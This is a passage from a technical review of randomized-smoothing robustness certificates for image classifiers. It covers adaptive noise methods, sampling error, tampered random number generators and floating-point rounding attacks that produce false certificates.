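If an attacker moves the image by less than R, the estimator returns the same σ, so the second classifier can be certified as in ordinary smoothing. Beyond that distance, σ can jump from 0.25 to 1.0 without affecting the proof. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of α. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, halving α lowers the largest possible radius only from about 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

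Sun and colleagues have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Their method avoids the limit found by Súkeník and colleagues because it certifies that σ is constant inside the ball. Sun and colleagues credit the Lipschitz version of the smoothing proof, but the half-space proof would work just as well when σ is constant there.

The deployed classifier is the certified one, since it runs the estimator on each image it receives and needs no record of the original. But an attacker can force it to abstain by making either of its two votes nearly tied.

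*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* had already certified the choice of noise in a different way. Its classifier tries the largest σ first and moves to a smaller one whenever the vote isn't confident enough. The certificate has to cover the stages that abstained as well as the one that answered, because an attacker might make an earlier stage confident in a wrong class. Sun and colleagues object that the largest σ with a confident vote often doesn't give the largest radius.

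The table compares certified accuracy for the two adaptive methods and for fixed noise, with 10,000 samples per vote. Only the adaptive methods include fine-tuning.

| Images | Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multi-scale | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 73.49% | 47.98% | 76.51% | 70.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 49.46% | 32.17% | 39.15% | 45.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 38.20% | 25.16% | 28.46% | 34.15% |
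| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 19.54% | 14.49% | 15.95% | 17.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.75 | 0% | 7.32% | 7.91% | 8.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 4.89% | 5.31% | 6.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 0% | 2.15% | 2.34% | 3.14% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
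| ImageNet | 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The dual method outperforms the multi-scale method at most radii. On CIFAR-10, it scores 57.48% against 54.78% at radius 0.25, and its relative gain at radius 1.0 is 15.7%. It does worse on unaltered images and much worse at radius 2.0 on ImageNet.

Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 does better than the dual method on both datasets at every radius in the table that σ = 0.5 can certify. At the larger radii, where σ = 1.0 is the only fixed noise level that can certify anything, the dual method is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 but well behind on ImageNet. Its main advantage is that one classifier covers small and large radii. One likely reason it falls behind is that the estimator has to choose σ from a very noisy image, since its own noise must be at least as large as the largest σ on the list. The dual method also takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing,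 at 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 14.07.

### Counting every look at the input

Differential privacy offers a different repair, in which the noise may depend on the input but only through copies that are already noisy. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, let a classifier look at an image several times, adding fresh Gaussian noise each time. What it does at each step can depend on what it saw in earlier steps. If the noise levels are σ₁ to σₖ, the certificate is the same as for a single look with noise σ, where

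1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ².

For example, two looks with noise of 0.707 are equivalent to one look with noise of 0.5. Averaging two independent copies would leave the same noise, so adapting between looks does not reduce the radius.

The proof works because the choice of what to do in the second step depends on the original image only through the first step's noisy output. The same output therefore leads to the same choice for x and x + δ. The attacker can make some first-step outputs more likely, but the first step's noise limits this influence, and the formula already accounts for it.

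Lyu and colleagues used this to defend against ℓ∞ attacks. Their first step predicts a mask that keeps the relevant pixels and dims the rest. The second step adds less noise to the masked image. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and blanks out the others, the second step needs only half the noise, because an attacker limited to a small change per pixel has fewer pixels to alter. Masking doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, since the attacker could concentrate the entire perturbation on the remaining pixels.

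The benefit depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. When Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images on 96 × 96 backgrounds, their adaptive mask reached 56.3% accuracy without an attack at σ = 1.0, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative. They designed this test to reward masking and used only 200 images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, a fixed mask did slightly better than the adaptive one. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about twice as long as with ordinary smoothing.

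Here too the deployed classifier is the certified one, provided that every vote repeats the whole process, including the prediction of the mask.

In this version the designer must fix each step's share of the noise budget in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement with a privacy filter, which keeps a running total and stops access to the image when the budget is used up. The paper applies the filter to a guided diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and moves towards the original image in small steps. Unlike ordinary guided purifiers, this model adds noise after each use of the image and counts that use against the budget.

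On 250 ImageNet images, the guided method with five inner votes certified 46.8% at radius 0 with σ = 1.5, compared with 45.6% for DensePure with five votes and 38.4% for one-step denoising. The lead over DensePure is three images. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising did best.

The printed algorithm also starts the budget for each pixel at 1/σ, while the proof needs it to start at 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.5, a program that followed the printed version would exceed the budget the proof allows, and its actual protection would match a σ of only about 1.22. The mistake may be only in the printed algorithm and not in the code, but the method's gains appear only at the noise levels where it would matter.

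### Noise chosen from the clean image

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel its own noise level, σᵢ. If R is the radius that the usual formula gives for noise of standard deviation 1, the certificate covers every δ with

√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < R.

The certified region is an ellipsoid, which allows larger changes to the pixels that get more noise. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is R times the smallest σᵢ. Hong and colleagues also report R times the geometric mean of the σᵢ, which describes the region's volume and can be much larger. If σᵢ is 0.25 for half the pixels and 1.0 for the other half, the geometric-mean figure is twice the guaranteed radius.

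The theorem still holds as long as the noise pattern is the same for every image. Two of Hong and colleagues' three methods for choosing the pattern meet this condition. One uses a pattern fixed in advance, and the other learns a single pattern for the whole dataset. The third, which is the most finely tuned, uses a neural network to produce a new pattern, σ(x), and an average offset, μ(x), for each image.

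Hong and colleagues argue that their method avoids the danger of noise that changes with the attacker's input, because its noise depends only on the clean image x. Their theorem keeps σ(x) and μ(x) fixed when the input becomes x + δ, so it certifies a classifier that receives the altered image but still uses the noise chosen for the original.

When an attacker submits x + δ, a deployed system has no access to the original x. The prediction algorithm generates the noise settings from its input, so it counts votes using σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), and the theorem does not cover that vote. A system that knew x could classify it directly and ignore the altered image. The per-image certificates are therefore valid for a classifier that nobody can deploy against an attacker, and don't apply to the one in the prediction algorithm.

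### A condition for any adaptive defence

The same problem can arise whenever a defence computes a setting from its input, such as a noise level, a mask, a number of purification steps or a set of updated weights. A certificate has to compare the complete program's output on x with its output on x + δ. The program must recompute every such setting from x + δ, and the proof has to cover the result.

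Sun and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't require the same network at every noise level, so their estimator can also send each image to a specialist network. The certificate stays valid because it covers the choice of specialist as well as the specialist's answer. If a system certified only the answer, an attacker might defeat it by causing the image to be sent to a different specialist.

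Some defences update their weights at test time and keep the changes for the next query. Earlier queries then become part of the input, as they do with the memory that Alfarra and colleagues use. The designer can reset the program before each query, or include the earlier queries in the threat model and prove a bound on their influence. Lyu and colleagues suggest that differentially private training, which adds noise to each weight update, might make such a proof possible for these defences, but they leave this to future work.

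## Sampling error and the quality of the random numbers

The smoothing theorem describes g, the classifier defined by the votes of every possible noisy copy of an input. A real program counts only a sample of these votes, so it can be wrong by chance. The probability of such an error in a single run is at most the failure probability α, provided that the random numbers are independent Gaussian draws.

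### What α covers

In Cohen and colleagues' procedures, α limits the chance that one run of CERTIFY returns a false certificate, or that one run of PREDICT returns a class other than g's. That chance comes only from the noise draws, because the image, which an attacker may have chosen, stays fixed.

Limiting each run's probability of error to α doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose g is robust at some radius on only ten of 10,000 images. With α = 0.001, CERTIFY could issue ten true certificates and about ten false ones, so about half the certificates would be wrong even though every run met the error limit.

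For 10,000 test images and α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10, and the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 99.995%. Dividing α by 10,000 gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates hold. With 100,000 votes per image, this lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

A published accuracy figure needs a smaller correction. If CERTIFY certifies Y of m images correctly at some radius, then with confidence 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

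(1/(1 − α)) · ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

For the 43% that Cohen and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, with 10,000 images and 99% confidence, this gives 42.8%.

### An attacker who can retry

Now suppose that a certificate is true and that an attacker submits 1,000 altered images inside the certified ball. PREDICT draws fresh noise each time and returns a wrong class with probability at most 0.001. The chance of at least one wrong answer is therefore at most

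1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The limit holds even if the attacker chooses each image after seeing the earlier answers, because it applies at every point in the ball. But it requires noise that the attacker can't predict. If the program reused the same 100 noise vectors for every query, an attacker who learned them could search for an image that makes the vote come out wrong, and α would no longer apply.

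An operator who expects many retries can lower α. With α at one in a million, 1,000 attempts have at most about a 0.1% chance of success. PREDICT would abstain more often, however. With 100 votes split between two classes, it would answer only if the leading class had at least 75 votes, instead of 67.

### Why real error rates are usually far lower

PREDICT returns a wrong class only if that class gets the most votes in the sample and leads by enough to prevent an abstention. The proof limits the probability of the second condition to α and allows the probability of the first to be as high as 1. When the right class has a clear lead, the probability of the first is almost zero.

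Even if two classes are almost tied, PREDICT with 100 votes and α = 0.001 returns the wrong one only about 0.044% of the time, which reduces the 63% to about 35%. If the right class has 60% of the true vote, the chance of a wrong answer falls below one in 20 million per query. When σ = 0.5 and the right class has 99% of the vote at the original image, the theorem guarantees it at least 60% anywhere within 1.03 of that image, while the full certified radius is 1.163. Retrying is therefore useful only near the edge of the certified ball, and only if the base classifier is close to the worst case there.

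Cohen and colleagues compared PREDICT's answers on ImageNet with the winner of a vote over 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The share of answers that differed rounded to 0% at every sample size they tried.

CERTIFY is somewhat conservative too. A false certificate requires an overestimate of the vote share, but an overestimate doesn't always make the certificate false, because g is often robust well beyond the radius that its true vote share guarantees. Overestimates are also rarer than α suggests. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that with 100,000 votes CERTIFY can never overestimate a true share above 0.99993, because the Clopper–Pearson bound can't go any higher.

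### Certifying with 100,000 votes and answering with 100

Published certificates usually use 100,000 votes per image, but a service that has to answer quickly may use 100. The certificate still applies to g, and PREDICT still returns g's class or abstains with probability at least 1 − α, where α is set separately from the certificate's. The chance that either step fails is at most the sum of the two α values, so if both are 0.001, a single query inside the certified ball gets a wrong class with probability at most 0.2%.

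The certificate doesn't guarantee that the service will return a prediction. If an image's correct class gets 60% of the votes and a single rival gets the rest, CERTIFY gives the image a radius of about 0.24σ using 100,000 votes. But PREDICT, using 100 votes, abstains on it about 90% of the time, even without an attack.

Most ordinary images aren't that close. The table gives PREDICT's results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

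| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 cuts abstentions by 11 percentage points, but seven of those become wrong answers and only four become correct. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using 100 copies loses little accuracy, since g itself was wrong on most of the images where PREDICT abstained. Using 10,000 copies also takes 100 times as long. These rates are for unaltered images, and an attacker can make PREDICT abstain much more often.

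A service could instead run CERTIFY on each image it receives. If an attacker moved the original by less than the returned radius, the original lies inside the certified ball around the received image, so g gives both the same class. But this takes 100,000 votes per query. With 100 votes, even a unanimous result certifies a radius of at most 1.50σ.

### Shortcuts that break the estimate

The simplest shortcut is to put the observed vote share into the radius formula. The observed share is too high about half the time. The formula is exact for a linear base classifier, so about half of that classifier's certificates would be false.

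Another shortcut is to use the same votes to choose the leading class and estimate its share. Suppose two classes each have almost exactly half of the true vote. If CERTIFY picks one before drawing the second batch, it issues a false certificate only when that class gets an unusually high count in that batch, which has probability at most α. If the program instead picks whichever class has more votes in the batch used for the estimate, an unusually high count for either class produces a false certificate, and the probability can reach 2α.

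The bias grows with the number of competing classes. If 1,000 classes each have 0.1% of the true vote and the program draws 100 votes, the lower bound for whichever class leads is too high about 14% of the time. CERTIFY would abstain here because no class comes close to half the votes, but the bound still fails more often than its stated error rate.

A third shortcut is to draw a new batch whenever the certified radius is smaller than hoped. Each batch has a 0.1% chance of giving a radius larger than justified, so keeping the largest of ten radii raises the failure probability to almost 1%. According to Voráček, the first test already uses the entire allowed failure probability, leaving none for a second.

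### Better estimates with the same guarantee

The standard bound wastes some of α because a vote count is a whole number. With n votes there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and they can't match the permitted error exactly for every true share. Voráček adds a random number W, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If X is the random count for a class with true share p, and k is the observed count, the new bound is the p that solves

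P(X > k) + W · P(X = k) = α.

With W = 1 this is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and any smaller W gives a higher bound. The chance of an overestimate is now exactly α, and Voráček proves that no valid method gives tighter bounds. The gain is largest for nearly unanimous votes. If all 100,000 votes agree and W is 0.5, the radius rises from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ.

The improvement comes from letting overestimates occur with probability α, when previously they were rarer. If the vote is unanimous and W falls below α, the bound is 1 and the formula returns an infinite radius. The guarantee allows this because it happens at most once in 1,000 runs, but few users would want to rely on that certificate. The program must also draw W only once, since redrawing it until the radius looked good would be another form of retrying.

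Voráček also shows how to use the runner-up's votes without dividing α among all the classes. The program chooses the leading class, then computes an upper bound from the highest count among the others. The true runner-up can't have more votes than that, so this bound is at least as high as one computed from its own count. α therefore only has to be split between two bounds, even with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

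The largest savings come from deciding during sampling when to stop. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and with probability 1 − α all of the intervals are correct at once. The program can therefore check as often as it likes. Voráček builds these sequences in two ways:

- The first recomputes the interval when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on. It allows the checks failure probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α.
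- The second imagines a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were p. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. If the gambler manages it, the program rules out p. It does this for every possible p at once.

To decide whether CIFAR-10 images were certifiable at a chosen radius, the betting method needed an average of 531 votes at radius 0.5 and 2,130 at radius 2.0, compared with 1,976 and 4,623 for an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. With a retrained network, the averages at radius 0.5 were 2,206 for the betting method and 4,150 for the earlier one. The saving varies, but all of these averages are far below 100,000. The betting method only tests whether an image can be certified at one radius and doesn't find the largest radius possible. Images close to the threshold still take many votes.

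### Replacing the votes with a surrogate

Some recent methods save more time by changing what they estimate. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once on the clean image and approximate how noise would affect its output:

1. Treat the network, up to its last layer, as a linear function near the image.
2. Use this to approximate the noisy class scores by a Gaussian distribution, which also allows for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
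3. Replace that with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 lists, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put a Clopper–Pearson bound into the usual radius formula.

Certification time fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 on ImageNet. For one network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

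The confidence bound covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that this distribution is close to the Gaussian approximation when the scores vary little. But they don't subtract the remaining error from the vote share, and the theorem doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

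Their own results suggest that the error is very large. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires the predicted class to win at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. For a network trained without noise, the surrogate's estimates meet this threshold, with a correct prediction, on 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary smoothing, which counts actual votes, certified 0.0% of images at that radius for a network trained without noise. If the surrogate's vote shares were right, ordinary smoothing would have certified almost as many images as the surrogate did.

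The method still gives a lower bound, at the stated confidence, on how often the class is predicted under the surrogate distribution. It does not bound how often the real network predicts that class, so its radii are estimates rather than certificates for g.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

The quick test of Zargarbashi and colleagues has a valid proof, but of a weaker promise. It approves an image if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold, which they set by running ordinary smoothing once on a few hundred clean images. If x is a future clean image and x̃ its altered version, the guarantee is

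P( the prediction differs between x and x̃, and the test approves x̃ ) ≤ α.

Here α is usually 5%, and the probability is over the choice of image as well as the noise. CERTIFY's 0.1% applies separately to every image, including one an attacker picks. With a 5% average, the test can still fail every time on some images, and an attacker who finds one can keep submitting it. The guarantee therefore assumes that the attacker can alter clean images but can't choose which images are submitted.

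The guarantee limits wrong approvals to 5% of all images, not 5% of the images the test approves. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test approves 56% of images, so up to 9% of those approvals could be wrong. The measured rate was lower, at 2.29% of all images. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a single set can give a rate above 5%. This happened in one experiment with a vision transformer, where the rate was 5.79%.

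To allow for an attack, the method applies the smoothing theorem to the approval itself. An attacker who moves the image by r can raise an approval rate of q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). With σ = 0.5, keeping the rate under attack below 5% requires a rate on clean images below 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.41% for r = 0.5 and 0.083% for r = 0.75. The calibration formula adds one imaginary failure to be safe, so with 500 images the lowest rate it can establish is 1/501, or about 0.2%. That is too high for r = 0.75, so the method approves nothing at that radius.

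| ImageNet radius | Approved by smoothing | Approved by the quick test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | None |

Choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 copies, so the total is 51 runs of the model, compared with 2,000 for the smoothing procedure they used. Needing so many fewer runs helps someone who wants to screen a large image collection and can tolerate a known error rate, but the method is a poor fit for a login system that an attacker can try repeatedly.

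### Tampered random numbers

All of these calculations assume that the noise is drawn from the intended distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who controls only the random number generator. They cite a precedent from cryptography, the generator Dual EC DRBG, which the US National Security Agency backdoored and promoted as a standard.

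They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes each, first with Gaussian noise and then with other distributions. One of these was the half-normal distribution, which makes every negative noise value positive. This reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.15, but the program still multiplies by 0.25 when it computes the radius. The number of correct predictions fell from 374 to 314, a drop that a user might not notice. Uniform noise inflated more radii but left only 140 correct predictions.

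Dahiya and colleagues then hid the change inside PCG64, NumPy's default generator. NumPy turns each 64 random bits from PCG64 into a Gaussian number by dividing the bell curve into layers. Eight bits choose the layer, one sets the sign and the other 55 set the position within the layer. The attacks altered each group in turn. Only the sign attack fits the paper's description of changing a single bit in every 64.

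| Change to the noise | Radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal noise | 28% of images | 76 times |
| Uniform noise | 35% | 14 times |
| Laplace noise | 9% | 6 times |
| Sign bit, always positive | 28% | 81 times |
| Sign bit, weakest version | 9% | 18 times |
| Layer bits, strongest version | 26% | 41 times |
| Layer bits, weakest version | 7% | 6 times |
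| Position bits, strongest version | 4% | 2 times |

The 81-fold inflation is less worrying than the 28%. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes, no radius can exceed about 0.80, so the original radius on that image must have been below 0.01. Dahiya and colleagues infer the danger of inflated radii from the attacks of Cohen and colleagues, which succeeded on 17% of ImageNet images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius. An inflated radius can still be true if g is more robust than the theorem guarantees, but it is no longer proven.

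Drawing more votes doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vote share. An attacker can also shrink the radii, so that the user wastes computing time on more votes or distrusts a sound prediction.

### Can tests detect the tampering?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes 15 tests for random bits. Dahiya and colleagues report that their attacks evade these tests at default settings, but the result depends on how many bits the user tests. On streams of a million bits, three of the tests detected every attack. For the weakest sign and layer attacks, pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits, while NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for those three tests.

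Length matters because a bias is easier to distinguish from chance in a longer sequence. If the sign bit is always 0, ones make up 49.2% of all bits instead of 50%. That is a shortfall of less than one in 100 bits, but about 7,800 in a million bits, where chance alone typically shifts the count by about 500.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies uses about 31 million random numbers, or two billion bits, which is plenty of data to test. Checking the average noise value would be enough to detect the strongest sign attack, because the average should be close to 0 and is about 0.2. Subtler attacks are harder to detect this way. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, detected all the sign attacks from 5,000 numbers but missed the weakest layer attack. No single test of this kind detected every attack reliably, and the untampered PCG64 generator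 failed one of these tests.

Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing the Gaussian numbers as well as the raw bits, with several tests and about 100,000 samples. A cryptographically secure generator isn't enough, because an attacker can tamper with the step that turns its bits into Gaussian noise. They want machine learning standards to cover that step, and they want designers of critical systems to review its code as carefully as the generator's. Running the full NIST suite takes hours, so they suggest separate tests for approving a system and for monitoring it in use.

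## Rounding error and the program that actually runs

Proofs about neural networks use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. The errors are usually far too small to matter, but an attacker can search for inputs where they change the answer, or build a network that magnifies the errors.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

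Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

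The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A computer that works out 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it adds the 1 last. Neural networks add up long lists of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders, so the same weights and image can give slightly different scores on two machines.

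### A false smoothing certificate

Rounding can also reveal where a noisy value came from. In three-digit arithmetic, suppose the original value is 6.50. Noise of −6.38 gives 0.120, and the next available noise value, −6.37, gives 0.130. No noise value gives 0.123, so anyone who sees 0.123 can rule out 6.50 as the original.

Voráček and Hein (2022) used rounding error to obtain a false certificate in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Their base classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, then adds 210/255 back. It returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the result always equals x, so every input would get class 1. On a computer, x reliably gets class 1 only if it was made by adding noise to 210/255, because that addition has already rounded off the digits that the test would remove.

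With σ = 0.5, practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0, which is 0.82 away. Yet the usual formula certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, or 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the certified region wrongly includes 0. Sampling error can't explain the contradiction, since 46% is about 25 standard errors below one half.

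An image provides thousands of these clues. Voráček and Hein tested single pixel values with σ = 1. For each value of at least 5/255, they could find another value, at most two brightness levels away, that could have produced less than 99% of the first value's noisy copies. That is weak evidence from one value, but if half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image provide it, the chance that both images could have produced the same noisy copy is at most

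0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 0.0000002.

The smoothing theorem relies on the two clouds of noisy copies overlapping heavily. On a computer, they can have almost no points in common.

Voráček and Hein then built a classifier that stores 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. If a noisy input could have come from a stored image, the classifier returns that image's class. Otherwise it uses only the first pixel value. Standard smoothing certified all 1,000 images at radius 3, but every one had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Lowering nearly every value by one brightness level stopped the classifier from recognising the image, and a large change to the first value then determined the class.

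A company could combine this classifier with an ordinary network, so that the stored images get large certificates and all other images get normal predictions. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The company would need to know the test images in advance.

### Smoothing with exact noise

One possible fix is to treat rounding as an extra attack, of around 10⁻⁸ per value in 32-bit arithmetic, and prove that it can't change the base classifier's answer. This fails for the deep networks used in smoothing because multiplying the Lipschitz constants of their layers gives bounds between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, far too large to rule out a change.

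Voráček and Hein instead remove the rounding error from the noise. They place a rounding step in front of the base classifier, so that it receives only whole brightness levels, including levels below 0 and above 255 to leave room for the noise. The theorem still applies, because the rounding step counts as part of the base classifier. If x is the original level and σ is also in brightness levels, the probability that the noisy value rounds to level t is

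Φ((t + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((t − ½ − x)/σ),

except at the two ends of the range, which absorb the tails. The program can draw t directly and never has to add Gaussian noise to the image:

1. Compute the probabilities once, in high-precision arithmetic, and turn them into a table of thresholds.
2. Draw a random 64-bit whole number and use the table to convert it into a whole number of brightness levels.
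3. Add this to the pixel value. Both are whole numbers, so the sum is exact.
4. If a random number lands exactly on a threshold, so that the correct level is uncertain, count that copy's vote against the class.

Step 4 is almost never needed, because the chance of landing on any threshold is below four in a million, even for 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph.

In the original example, this procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which excludes the adversarial example at 0.82. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Voráček and Hein tested, certified accuracy stayed within one percentage point of standard smoothing's. They found no sign that rounding had inflated those networks' certificates, though they point out that not finding a counterexample doesn't rule one out.

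| Certification time per image | Standard | Exact noise, reused | Exact noise, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Voráček and Hein describe the extra running time as negligible, which is true if the program draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Each certificate on a fixed test set keeps its stated failure probability, although the errors are no longer independent. But a public service needs fresh noise for each query, and with fresh noise the method took about three times as long as standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 15 times as long on ImageNet. A faster sampler might reduce this slowdown.

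The method suits images because their pixel values are already whole numbers. For other data, the program can first round the input to a grid and subtract the distance moved from the radius. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, this costs at most about 0.028. (The paper prints 0.055, twice the value its formula gives.)

Haowen Lin and colleagues proposed smoothing with whole-number arithmetic in 2021. Voráček and Hein object that this method can certify only a coarse set of radii. They also found a step in its proof that fails for discrete noise, and could not confirm that the method is correct.

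Some smoothing work still does not use exact noise. Khilji and colleagues (2026) state the numerical scope of their results and do not claim that the results are sound against an attacker who exploits rounding.

### Searching at the edge of the radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for violations without planting anything in the model. If rounding makes a computed radius slightly too large, there may be an adversarial example in the thin shell between the true radius and the computed one. PGD is too coarse to find it, so they search in three steps:

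1. Find the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. For a linear classifier, the weights give this direction. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each input, so the attack uses the gradient there and updates it as the input moves.
2. Move the input in that direction by the computed radius.
3. Randomly replace each entry of the change with itself or one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. Do this many times and check whether any version changes the class without exceeding the radius.

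For one MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925. The search found an adversarial change with a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

Software also rounds the length it computes for a change, so Jin and colleagues used two tests of whether a change falls within the radius. The weak test uses the length that ordinary software computes, which may be too small. The strong test uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true length.

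| Classifier | Success, weak test | Success, strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Ordinary network, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | Not tested |
| Network with positive hidden weights, mixed-integer verifier | 60.76% | Not tested |
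| Smoothed network | Up to 21.11% | Not tested |

The correct figure is 0% for every row except smoothing, which allows a small failure probability. The 50% arises because rounding is about as likely to raise a computed radius as to lower it. The much lower rates under the strong test suggest that many successes under the weak test depended on an error in measuring the attack.

For the two verifiers, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example for each image, then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius exactly equal to the example's distance from the image. The 15.83% is therefore the error rate at the radius most likely to expose a false certificate, not the share of certificates that are false at a standard radius.

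Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding error. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large and very small numbers for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With four decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack success rate on random linear classifiers to 0% under both tests, but they did not try it on neural networks.

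### The dispute over smoothing

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce Jin and colleagues' attack on smoothing and suspect that it found sampling errors. Jin and colleagues ran the smoothed classifier on 1,000 slightly different changes to an image and counted a success if any majority vote returned a different class. Voráček and Hein argue that showing a violation requires a confidence bound at the attacked point too.

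Without that bound, a few majority votes that go wrong by chance can look like violations. If the correct class has 60% of the true vote at the attacked point, a majority vote over 100 noisy copies still goes wrong about 1.7% of the time. At least one error in 1,000 independent attempts is then almost certain, even with perfect arithmetic.

The results of Jin and colleagues fit this explanation:

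| σ | Success with 100 votes | Success with 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

More votes reduce sampling error but don't affect rounding error. They also tend to increase the certified radius, which should make the attack easier, but the attack's success rate fell at every noise level. The attack succeeded most often with extreme noise on pixel values between 0 and 1. At σ = 7 with 100 votes, the program certified only 1,042 of 2,115 images, which suggests that many votes were close.

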